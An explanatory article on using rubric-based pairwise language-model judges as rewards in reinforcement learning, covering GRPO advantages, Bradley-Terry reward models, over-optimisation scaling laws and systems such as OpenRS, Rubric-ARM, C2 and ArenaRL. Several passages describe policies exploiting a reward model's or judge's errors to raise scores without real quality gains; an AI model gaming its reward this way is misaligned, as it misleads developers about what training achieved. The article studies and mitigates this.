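# Rubric-based pairwise judges as reward signals in reinforcement learning from feedback

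## What is a reward signal in training from feedback, and what does a scalar reward model do?

A rubric-based pairwise judge is a language model that compares two responses to the same prompt against a list of written criteria and picks the better one. Developers turn its choices into a reward signal, the numbers that determine which responses a second language model becomes more likely to write. Reward signals are used in reinforcement learning from feedback, a late stage of training for a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes responses, a person or a program assesses them, and training makes responses like the better ones more likely.

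In mathematics and programming, a program can assess a response by comparing it with a known answer or running a set of tests. A letter of condolence, a piece of career advice or a travel plan has no known answer, so its quality depends on whether people would find it good. But people are too slow and too expensive to read the many thousands of responses that a training run produces. Developers therefore need a stand-in for human opinion, usually a scalar reward model, which is a network that has learned from human preferences to give any response a single number. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the procedure into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model. He calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective", and most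 of the method's difficulties arise because the reward is only a proxy.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. At each step, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, which together form a group. A reward function gives each rollout a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable, and the process repeats with new prompts. Training never gives the policy a model answer, so it can only favour the better rollouts in a group, even when all of them are poor.

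"High" and "low" need a standard of comparison. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets one from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the group's own average as the standard. The number that it computes for each rollout is the advantage:

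A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose that four rollouts receive the rewards 9, 7, 7 and 1. Their mean is 6, and the rewards differ from it by +3, +1, +1 and −5. The squares of these differences add up to 36. Dividing by four, following the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), gives a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so the advantages are +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. (Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives a standard deviation of 3.46 and shrinks every advantage in the same proportion.) Every token, or word fragment, of a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update pushes the probability of the first response up, the middle two up a third as hard, and the last one down hardest. GRPO also clips the update to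 keep the new policy close to the one that generated the rollouts. If all four rewards had been equal, every difference from the mean would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

Adding 100 to all four rewards, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. The second can be a problem, because it means the division erases the size of the gap between good and bad. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe published by Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a case with 16 rollouts of which one succeeds. That rollout receives an advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit, so noise in the grading can change the policy as much as a real solution does. For the stage that trains web search, they dropped the division and subtracted only the mean. In two runs that differed in nothing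 else, the run without the division scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions over the course of training, against 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it. This controlled comparison covers only one pair of runs on one kind of task, but it shows that how a reward is processed after it is computed can matter a good deal.

The last part of the loop is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the responses that the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under the policy than under the starting model. With π for the policy, π_ref for the starting model, x for the prompt and y for the response, training maximises

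E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

and β sets the price of drift. A response that has become ten times likelier adds log 10, about 2.3, to the average. Developers who use PPO commonly subtract the penalty from the reward itself, whereas *DeepSeekMath* puts it into the training loss as a separate term, which leaves the advantages untouched.

### How a scalar reward model learns

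OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern that most later work follows. Contractors ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs with a known winner. The researchers then took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its final layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

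What connects that number with the contractors' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that response a beats response b as

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs, so that the preferred response in each pair gets a high probability of winning.

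The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no probability and no loss, so the data cannot determine that constant, and a score of 4 has meaning only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. In Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used one reward model to score the responses in several public preference datasets. In a dataset of conversations from a public chatbot arena, the responses that people preferred averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In HH-RLHF, an older set of much shorter exchanges, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. Rufus-Air warns that the scores share no zero across datasets, so these averages do not show that the preferred responses in HH-RLHF are worse than the rejected ones in the arena dataset. GRPO suits this limitation because it subtracts the group's mean score, which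 removes any constant the reward model added for the prompt.

A scalar reward model is trained on comparisons between pairs of responses, but it scores each response separately. Its scores rank all responses to a prompt in a single order, even when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In the InstructGPT work, contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on four groups of contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the choices of a fifth, unseen group 69.6% of the time. Much of this error rate of nearly 30% must come from disagreement among the people themselves, which no reward model could predict.

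### Over-optimisation

Even if a reward model ranks most pairs of responses the way people do, training can still exploit its errors. Training favours responses with high scores, and some responses score high because the reward model overrates them, not because they are good. Training finds more of these overrated responses as it optimises harder for the score. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

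Measuring it requires a reading of real quality at many points along a training run, which is costly if the readings come from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by putting a large "gold" reward model in the place of the people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, much smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and a policy trained against a proxy while the researchers watched the gold score. The gold score first rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve

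R(d) = d (α − γ log d)

fitted the reinforcement learning runs, α and γ being constants that depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1), and any training past that point makes the responses worse by the gold model's standard. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, while proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from did little better than chance.

The KL penalty helped less in these experiments than its wide use suggests. It acted like stopping the run early, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

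How far a policy can safely drift from its starting point depends on how much the reward model has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the gain in true reward. The limit grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, further drift does not raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly. For example, doubling the attainable gain requires going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The paper's experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the formula closely. However, they used simpler ways of favouring high-scoring responses than the training loop above, and in both studies the "true" quality is itself the output of a model. The curves therefore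 describe how one network's imitation of another breaks down under optimization. Human opinion probably behaves the same way, but this is an extrapolation.

### Judges, rubrics and five kinds of reward

A judge is a language model that writes assessments of responses. Developers can use an unmodified model with only instructions in its prompt, or train one for the task. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with weights. For a request to plan three days in Lisbon with a toddler, the criteria might be that the plan leaves time for naps (weight 3), keeps the walks short (weight 2) and gives opening hours (weight 1).

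Pointwise assessment evaluates each response on its own, while pairwise assessment compares two responses to the same prompt to determine which is better and by how much. A judge can do either with or without a rubric, so there are four kinds of judge reward to compare with the scalar model.

| Reward | Responses assessed at once | Written criteria | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One | None; the standard lies in the trained weights | One unbounded number |
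| Holistic score | One | None | A mark on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10 |
| Rubric score | One | Yes | A total built from the results on each criterion |
| Holistic comparison | Two | None | A winner, sometimes with a margin |
| Rubric comparison | Two | Yes | A winner and a margin, built from a verdict on each criterion |

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two pointwise judge rewards by training policies on rubric scores and on a judge's direct marks. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, uses pairwise rubric comparisons in place of a scalar reward model. GRPO requires one number for each rollout, which a comparison alone does not provide, so both pairwise rewards must first be converted.

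### The complaint against scalar models

Jia and colleagues argue that a scalar reward model compresses preferences with many dimensions into one opaque number. They say it also learns shortcuts, which are features that correlated with good responses in the preference data but didn't make them good, and that a policy trained on its scores then learns to produce those features. They argue that explicit principles that anyone can read and edit would hold up better.

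The complaint about scalar reward models is partly right, since no one can inspect a score of 17.06 to find out what earned it. A rubric changes how the reward is produced and whether a developer can check it, but GRPO still reduces every reward to one number per rollout before updating the policy. Over-optimisation is a risk with any imperfect proxy for human opinion, including a judge, because a policy can find the judge's errors. The complaint therefore depends on whether a judge with written criteria is more accurate than a scalar model, or harder to exploit, which only training runs can settle.

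Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead attribute the scalar models' failings to poor preference data. They assembled 26 million preference pairs, using people to verify labels and language models to extend them, and trained eight scalar models on the pairs with only the Bradley–Terry objective. Over seven benchmarks that test whether a model picks the better response, one of the 8-billion-parameter models averaged 79.3, against 70.4 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as judges. Both judges date from 2024, so the margin is little guide to how scalar models compare with the judges of 2026. Liu and colleagues also point out that such benchmarks do not reliably predict how good a policy a reward will produce. Still, their result weakens the idea that the scalar form is at fault, since the scores rose without a change in form.

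Developers still use scalar reward models. Rufus-Air, which appeared in September 2026, has eight training stages, the last of which uses GRPO with the same Skywork model as the reward. An earlier stage, on instruction following, uses a judge with a rubric, but the recipe leaves open-ended quality to the scalar model. It puts that stage last to limit how long the policy can exploit a soft reward. A length penalty lowers the scores of over-long responses only when those scores are positive. The penalty therefore treats zero as a meaningful threshold, although Bradley–Terry training gives it no special meaning.

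On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses with those of an older GPT-4, the final stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains are large for a method said to be outdated, but they come from comparing the model before and after this stage, and Chang and colleagues report no run that used a judge instead of the reward model. They also found limits consistent with the complaint. The reward model could not reliably assess prompts with complex constraints, and with a more varied set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They trained the final version on the simpler HH-RLHF prompts instead.

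## How does a judge compare two responses against written criteria?

The Open Rubric System (OpenRS), which Jia and colleagues released in February 2026, judges responses using an ordinary language model, written instructions and a little arithmetic. The judge model gets no training for the task, and all the criteria it is given for a good response are in text that a developer can read and change.

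### From general principles to a score for one pair

The text begins with a meta-rubric, which guides the judge in writing criteria but is not itself used to mark responses. The published version has about ten headings, including accuracy, information density, empathy and a "surprise factor", with notes under each. According to the notes on efficiency, for example, a response should give the most important information first and not restate the user's question. Developers can add a domain meta-rubric for fields with their own standards, such as creative writing or code. Only the criteria that the judge derives from these meta-rubrics change between comparisons.

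Given a prompt and two responses, the judge works through five steps:

1. It analyses the question and what the user wants from it.
2. It sets red lines for this question, such as a word limit that a response must not break or a fact that it must not get wrong.
3. It finds between one and five decisive differences between the responses and labels each by importance, from "veto" down to "highlight".
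4. It writes weighted criteria for an ideal response to this question, using the differences and the meta-rubric.
5. It compares the two responses on each criterion.

In the third step, the prompt requires the judge to describe what each response does before considering "what a good answer looks like". This order is meant to prevent vague criteria, such as "clear and helpful", that two competent responses would meet equally well.

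Each comparison in the last step yields a verdict from −2 to 2. A positive number means that the first response is better on that criterion, a negative number that it is worse, and zero that the two are equal. A program outside the judge then takes the weighted average. With w_k for the weight of criterion k and v_k for the verdict on it, the score is

s = (w_1 v_1 + … + w_K v_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

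A judge comparing two plans for the three days in Lisbon with a toddler might use the same criteria and weights as before: naps (3), short walks (2) and opening hours (1). The first plan is slightly better on naps (+1), slightly worse on walks (−1) and much better on opening hours (+2). Its score is (3 − 2 + 2) / 6 = 0.5, a modest win on a scale with a maximum of 2. The judge doesn't have to rate either plan in absolute terms, and anyone checking the result can see that the longer walks counted against the first plan.

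The result also depends on the weights, which the judge chooses for each pair. If the judge had given the walks a weight of 6, the same three verdicts would have produced −0.1 and the second plan would have won. A reader can check the calculation, but the verdicts and weights that go into it are still the judge's opinions.

The published prompt, a simplified version of the one in use, also allows a verdict of ±100 when one response crosses a red line and the other does not. In the formula above, a −100 on naps would lower the first plan's score to −50, and no other criterion could offset it. Separate programs test each response on its own for requirements that software can check, such as a word count.

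### Swapping the order

Language-model judges tend to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. OpenRS therefore runs every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. A response wins if both runs favour it, and OpenRS records a tie if the runs disagree. The first Lisbon plan would keep its win only if it also won when the judge read it second.

The second run doubles the computation, but it still requires less than the usual remedy of taking a majority vote over many runs, which Jia and colleagues consider too slow for use during training. They also want the judge to be able to declare a tie, because forcing it to choose between responses it cannot tell apart would add noise to the reward.

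Since one prompt covers everything from analyzing the question to giving the verdicts, the judge presumably writes new criteria in the second run. A tie may then come from the change in criteria rather than the order of the responses. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in Rubric-ARM, a trained system described in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judge uses the same rubric in both orders, and they average the two results, so a response earns 1 for winning twice, 0.5 for winning once and 0 for losing twice.

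Swapping the order of the responses cannot catch a mistake that the judge makes in both orders. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for advice on choosing a college and required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. Rubric-ARM wrote a correct criterion about the count, but its judge tried to count by reading and preferred the response with 13 in both orders in all three trials. A judge that could run a short program chose the right response in all six of its trials. Liu and Wang selected this case as an illustration, so it does not show how common such mistakes are.

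### Refining the meta-rubric

Jia and colleagues fit OpenRS's meta-rubric to human preferences without changing the judge's weights. They start with a version written by experts, and a smaller language model proposes edits that each add, delete or change a criterion. In every round, this model produces 32 new versions from the four that scored best in the previous round. The judge uses each version to compare about 2,000 pairs of responses that people have already labelled, and the version's score is the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with the human labels.

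The editing model receives these scores but not the pairs, which makes it harder to write criteria that suit only particular examples. Jia and colleagues also train the editing model during the search, using only the best four of the 32 versions. Most edits make the meta-rubric worse, and ordinary GRPO measures each edit against the group's average, so an edit that did slightly less damage than the others would get a positive advantage. When they left the editing model untrained, the search soon stopped making progress, and when they used ordinary GRPO, the results were erratic.

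People refine the domain meta-rubrics by hand, because repeating the search for every field would take too many resources. They look for recurring disagreements between the judge and human labels in each field, then approve or reject each proposed edit.

Human preferences still shape OpenRS, but it needs only 2,000 preference pairs, compared with the 26 million behind the Skywork reward models. With 2,000 pairs, an accuracy of about 85% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so the search will sometimes keep a version that scored well by luck. The benchmarks that Jia and colleagues used on the final version are a fairer test because they share no pairs with the 2,000.

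### Three sources of criteria

A developer can use the same criteria for every prompt, have a model write criteria for each prompt, or have it write criteria for each pair of responses, as OpenRS does.

Fixed criteria hold every response to the same standard, and people need to check them only once. But no short list can cover everything that matters in a medical answer, a poem and a travel plan. Jia and colleagues tested one system of this kind, Auto-Rubric, which infers general criteria from a small sample of preferences. With the same 235-billion-parameter judge as OpenRS, it matched 78.0% of the human preferences in a Chinese-language test set, against 82.3% for OpenRS. However, Auto-Rubric scored responses one at a time, unlike OpenRS, so the two systems differed in more than the source of their criteria.

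Criteria written for each prompt can be more specific and still apply equally to every response. In *RubricBench* (2026), a collection of 1,147 response pairs for testing judges, experts wrote the criteria from the instruction alone. This was meant to prevent "response-aware leakage", in which the responses influence the standard they have to meet. However, some of the criteria will not help a judge choose between two particular responses, because both meet them or both fail.

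Criteria written for each pair focus on how the two responses differ. Liu and Wang object that such criteria can miss a requirement that all the observed responses meet or all of them break, and may not suit other responses. This does little harm in a single comparison, because a fault that both responses share doesn't affect which one is better. It matters more when a developer wants to use results from different pairs together, because a win by 0.5 on naps and opening hours is hard to compare with a win by 0.5 on price and restaurants.

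Jia and colleagues tested the parts of OpenRS by changing one at a time, always using the 235-billion-parameter judge. They used two benchmarks. The first, RewardBench v2, gives each prompt one good response and several worse ones, and the judge succeeds only if the good one beats all the others. The second, the Chinese set, consists of votes by users of a public chatbot arena.

| Version | RewardBench v2 (%) | Chinese preferences (%) |
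|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Both responses visible, but no step for listing differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Each response scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Unrefined meta-rubric | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Writing the criteria without seeing the responses lowered the score by 4.5 points on RewardBench v2 and by 6.8 on the Chinese set, where the prompts span more than 40 categories and tastes differ more. Most of the benefit came from seeing the responses at all, since leaving out only the list of differences lowered the score by less than two points on either benchmark. The losses overlap, so they cannot be added together. The results have no error bars, so a gap of 0.1 between two rows is not evidence of a real difference.

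Reverting to the experts' original meta-rubric caused the largest drop on both benchmarks. On the Chinese set, the 235-billion-parameter judge then scored below both of the study's 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which scored 79.6% and 76.4%. The procedure therefore also needs well-chosen principles to beat a good scalar model.

### Criteria chosen to fit a preference

A judge that has read both responses may already favour one of them when it writes the criteria. It could then choose criteria and weights that make that response win, so the rubric would only justify the judge's existing preference.

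Jia and colleagues reply that OpenRS bases its criteria on observable differences and never uses human labels to write the criteria for a pair. They add that listing the differences first and calculating the score outside the judge both reduce the risk, though they accept that neither removes it. Some other methods do use human labels to write criteria. A prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives a model two responses, labels A as preferred, and asks for criteria such that "A satisfies each rubric strictly more than B".

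Withholding the label keeps the judge from reasoning backwards from a known answer, but it can still reason backwards from its own preference. Calculating the score outside the judge offers little protection because the judge still supplies all the numbers, and changing one weight reversed the result in the Lisbon example. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct a preference unrelated to order. A judge biased toward long responses could find reasons to prefer the longer one both times.

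The ablation results are a better defence. Letting the judge see the responses improved its agreement with people, so the benefit of the extra information outweighed any bias it introduced. Higher agreement may be enough for a reward signal, but it is not enough for a developer who reads the criteria to find out why a response won, because a judge can reach the right verdict and give the wrong reasons for it.

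### Training a model to write or apply criteria

Several other systems train the model that writes the criteria, the judge that applies them, or both. Most of them draw on *OpenRubrics* (2025), which introduced a way to produce criteria in bulk from existing preference data. A language model is shown a preferred and a rejected response and proposes criteria that separate them. Some are "hard rules", which the prompt states explicitly, and others are "principles", such as sound reasoning or a consistent style. A filter then discards any rubric that does not reproduce the human preference labels. Finally, as Liu and Wang explain, a smaller model is trained to write similar criteria from the prompt alone, without seeing the responses to be judged.

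Rubric-ARM starts from the same data. Xu and colleagues first train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate existing examples. One copy, the generator, learns to write rubrics, and the other, the judge, learns to compare responses. They then train the two in turn, holding the other fixed. The judge earns a reward when its verdict matches the human preference, and the generator earns one when its rubric leads the judge to that verdict. The judge goes first in each cycle because the generator's reward is noisier. The generator's reward depends on the judge's mistakes and varies from one rubric to the next, whereas the judge works with a single stored rubric for each pair. Xu and colleagues prove that this makes the generator's updates more variable, provided that its gradients are not too small compared with the judge's.

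Rewarding correct verdicts does not necessarily produce the criteria a person would choose. Liu and Wang compared generated criteria with the experts' criteria in RubricBench. They used F1, which combines the share of the experts' criteria that a generator reproduces with the share of its own criteria that the experts also wrote. On instruction-following prompts, Rubric-ARM, which both had worked on, scored 34.9 out of 100, while a new generator trained on criteria written without seeing any response scored 46.3.

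Liu and Wang then trained the new generator further, with a reward for correct verdicts. Average verdict accuracy across their benchmarks rose slightly, from 68.1% to 69.1%, but agreement with the experts fell to 38.1. The generator dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities such as accuracy. Liu and Wang attribute this shift to ties. Two responses often both pass or both fail a yes-or-no rule, and the generator got no reward for a tie, so training moved it toward criteria that responses can meet to different degrees.

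Other generators read both responses when they write the criteria, as the OpenRS judge does. To tie such criteria to evidence, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, have their teacher model assess each response and quote supporting words from the prompt and the response before it proposes any criteria. The generator needed only 3,000 training examples. With its criteria, an unmodified 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, and training the judge as well raised this to 87.0%. They also found that many rubrics are longer than necessary. When they deleted criteria from an existing training set and retrained a reward model on the rest, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points.

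Poor criteria can do more damage than superfluous ones. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) collected 300 difficult pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style. For each pair, they had a model write several rubrics and asked GPT-5 to rate them. A judge based on Qwen3-8B chose the better response 61.0% of the time without a rubric and 62.4% with a random one. Highly rated rubrics raised its accuracy to 74.7%, but poorly rated ones lowered it to 49.3%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well a rubric separated the right response from the wrong one, so some of this gap comes from how the rubrics were selected. Even so, the judge clearly followed bad criteria that it would have done better to ignore.

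C2 trains a judge to reject misleading rubrics. For each labelled pair of responses, a generator model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure the judge's margin, which is the log-probability it gives the right verdict minus the log-probability it gives the wrong one. A rubric is helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric, and misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller than it was without one. If the margin starts at 0.5, a rubric that raises it to 1.2 is helpful, one that lowers it to −0.4 is misleading, and one that lowers it to 0.2 is neither. The generator learns from the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. The judge learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before it reaches a verdict, and if it labels the rubric misleading, it compares the responses again without one.

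This worked well with Qwen3-8B. When 90% of the rubrics were poor, C2 was right about 70% of the time, against 52% for a judge that couldn't reject them. On four standard benchmarks it averaged 78.5%, against 74.7% for a judge that used no rubrics, and it matched that judge's score when given rubrics from a model four times the size. The weaker Tulu3-8B-SFT gained less. Rejecting bad rubrics only partly made up for lacking good ones, as it averaged 58.3% with C2 but 70.4% with rubrics from the larger model. When most of the rubrics were good, it sometimes rejected ones that would have helped.

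### Accuracy against a scalar model of the same size

With its largest judge, which has 235 billion parameters, OpenRS averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks. The best scalar reward model that Jia and colleagues tested averaged 84.3%, but it has only 8 billion parameters. They also made a fairer comparison between OpenRS with an unmodified Qwen3-8B as its judge and a scalar reward model that Skywork trained from Qwen3-8B.

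| Benchmark | OpenRS with Qwen3-8B (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 92.4 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 89.5 | 73.4 |
| RewardBench v2 | 75.1 | 78.2 |
| Chinese preferences | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Average | 82.6 | 77.6 |

OpenRS leads by five points on average, but it wins on only two of the four benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content when the style is misleading, and JudgeBench tests whether it can recognise factual and logical errors. A judge that can write out its reasoning probably has an advantage on both over a network that outputs a number straight away. The small judge also declared more ties on the two benchmarks it lost.

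The loss to the scalar model on the Chinese preferences matters most for open-ended training, because they are ordinary users' votes on ordinary requests. The scalar model's true lead may be even larger. Jia and colleagues marked what they took to be obvious errors in the human labels, partly by consulting several language-model judges, and this could have biased the benchmark towards judges of the same kind.

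The RewardBench v2 result also contains a discrepancy. For each of the five larger judges, the scores in the benchmark's six categories average out to the reported total. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, they average 71.1%, but the reported total is 75.1%. If the lower figure is correct, the overall average for OpenRS falls to 81.6%, which is still four points ahead. In the same breakdown, the small judge scores well above the Skywork model on mathematics (92.9% against 77.0%) but far below it on judging whether a response stays relevant to the question (54.2% against 96.4%).

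Jia and colleagues attribute the small judge's weaknesses to its size, and the larger judges do score higher. But the refinement of the meta-rubric may also have contributed, because the search used the 235-billion-parameter judge to score every candidate. It therefore selected principles that work for that model, which the smaller one may not apply as well.

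## How are comparisons turned into a reward for each response?

GRPO needs a single numerical reward for each rollout, but a pairwise judge compares two rollouts at a time. A developer therefore has to decide which pairs in a group to compare and how to combine the results into rewards. The choice of pairs also largely determines how much compute is needed, since the judge is often much larger than the policy and generates reasoning for every pair.

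### Comparing every pair

In a round-robin, every rollout meets every other. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so a judge that reads each pair in both orders has to run 56 times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, use a round-robin to train models that generate images, though the conversion would work equally well for text. The reward for each image is its win rate:

w_i = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

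Here G is the size of the group. GRPO's formula then turns the win rates into advantages.

Suppose a judge compares every pair of four responses and consistently ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every group of four with a consistent order gets these same advantages, even if the responses are almost equally good, because a win rate does not reflect how much better the winner was in each comparison.

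If the judge instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three to D, then A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons. Each gets an advantage of 0.58, and D gets −1.73. The round-robin scores A, B and C as tied, which is reasonable because the verdicts give little basis for ranking them against each other.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, because doubling the group from eight to sixteen responses raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120. *IRPM* (2026) avoids comparisons during reinforcement learning by first using them to train a judge that scores each response alone. Other methods still compare responses during reinforcement learning but make fewer comparisons.

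### Using one rollout as the anchor

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, an earlier project by the team behind OpenRS, compare every rollout with the same opponent, the anchor. For a group of eight, this takes seven pairs, or 14 calls to the judge with both orders. Their algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO), has five steps:

1. The policy samples a group of rollouts for a prompt.
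2. The program picks one of them at random as the anchor.
3. The judge compares each of the others with the anchor and gives both responses a score from 0 to 10.
4. A rollout earns +1 if it outscores the anchor "in all voting conditions", and −1 otherwise.
5. That reward serves directly as the advantage, without GRPO's subtraction or division.

The anchor comes from the policy's own group, so nobody has to supply a model answer, and the standard rises as the policy improves.

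Writing-Zero (Jia and colleagues) omits the normalisation, arguing that the expected advantage is already zero. Two rollouts from the same policy are equally likely to beat each other, so wins and losses should cancel over many random draws. This argument only works if every comparison has a clear winner, because BRPO treats a tie as a loss. If one comparison in five were a tie, 40% of the rollouts would earn +1 and 60% would earn −1, an average of −0.2. A constant offset like this doesn't bias the update on average, but it adds noise. Treating ties as losses also penalises a response that matches the anchor as heavily as one that is far worse.

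Within a single group, the average reward can be much further from zero. If the best of eight rollouts is the anchor, the other seven all get −1, and if the worst is the anchor, they all get +1. With a consistent judge, one or the other happens in a quarter of groups. BRPO's dynamic sampling step may remove some of these groups, because in the earlier algorithm that introduced it, the step discards groups in which every answer gets the same result.

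Even a well-placed anchor leaves many pairs of rollouts unordered. The seven other rollouts form 21 pairs. If the anchor ranks fourth in the group, it separates three better rollouts from four worse ones, which orders 12 of those pairs. If it ranks first or last, it orders none. A randomly drawn anchor orders seven pairs on average, a third of the total.

In OpenRS, Jia and colleagues also compare each rollout with an anchor, but they use the weighted score from −2 to 2 instead of a win or loss. Suppose that D is the anchor and that A, B and C score 0.5, 0 and −1 against it. D scores 0 because it ties with itself. The four scores have a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.545. The table compares the advantages that GRPO's formula would give with those from BRPO's original rule.

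| Rollout | Score against the anchor | Advantage with GRPO's formula | Advantage under BRPO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.15 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0.23 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1.61 | −1 |
| D (anchor) | 0 | 0.23 | Not compared |

With graded scores, training pushes C down hard and B slightly up, because B scored above the group's average. BRPO's rule pushes both down equally.

Graded scores still depend on the choice of anchor. If D were so poor that A, B and C beat it easily on every criterion, they might score 1.9, 2.0 and 1.8. Their advantages would be 0.58, 0.70 and 0.45, against −1.73 for D, so the update would mostly push the policy away from responses like D and do little to separate the best of the other three from the rest. A very strong anchor similarly compresses the scores at the bottom of the scale.

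A red line can have a similar effect, since crossing one could lower C's score to −50. Unless the program caps such scores, A and B would then have advantages of 0.59 and 0.57, and A's better score would make little difference.

OpenRS writes new criteria for each pair, so A's 0.5 and C's −1 may also rest on different criteria, yet GRPO would treat A as 1.5 points better than C. This problem is inferred from the design of OpenRS and has not been measured. Using one rubric for the whole group would avoid it but lose the accuracy that OpenRS gained from fitting criteria to each pair. BRPO's cruder rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it never compares the sizes of two wins, although the wins may still rest on different criteria.

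### A seeded knockout

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, train agents that plan journeys and write research reports. They object that an anchor shows how far each rollout exceeds the anchor but misses subtle differences between the others. Their solution is to use the anchor comparisons only to set up a tournament:

1. The policy writes one response by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token, and samples the others with some randomness. The greedy response is the anchor.
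2. The judge compares each of the others with the anchor and scores both responses. These scores put the whole group in a provisional order, with the anchor placed by its average.
3. The tournament pairs the top of this order with the bottom. Winners advance and losers drop out until one rollout remains.
4. Rollouts rank by how far they advanced. Average scores from earlier matches decide the order of those that lost in the same round.
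5. A rollout's reward is 1 − rank/(N − 1), where N is the size of the group and the winner has rank 0. GRPO's formula then gives the advantages.

Every match eliminates one rollout, so a group of eight needs seven matches after the seven seeding comparisons. That makes 14 pairs, or 28 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, half as many as a round-robin needs. The reduction grows with group size. Sixteen rollouts need 30 pairs instead of 120, while four need six under either method. In ArenaRL's travel-planning experiments, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed set of answers rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 41.8% with groups of sixteen.

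ArenaRL and OpenRS also differ in how they combine the results from the two orders. ArenaRL adds up each response's scores from both. If A leads 8 to 7 when it comes first and trails 6 to 8 when it comes second, B wins 15 to 14, whereas OpenRS would record a tie. ArenaRL uses the same written rubric for every comparison within a type of task, so changing criteria do not distort the ranking.

Seeding matters because a knockout can eliminate good rollouts early. In a randomly drawn bracket of eight, the two best rollouts have a three in seven chance of landing in the same half, in which case the second-best misses the final even if the judge makes no mistakes. A reliable provisional order would keep them apart, but this order comes from comparisons with a single anchor and can be wrong for the reasons described above. The judge also never compares the four first-round losers with one another.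 Their order, which determines half of the rewards in the group, depends on average scores from matches against partly different opponents.

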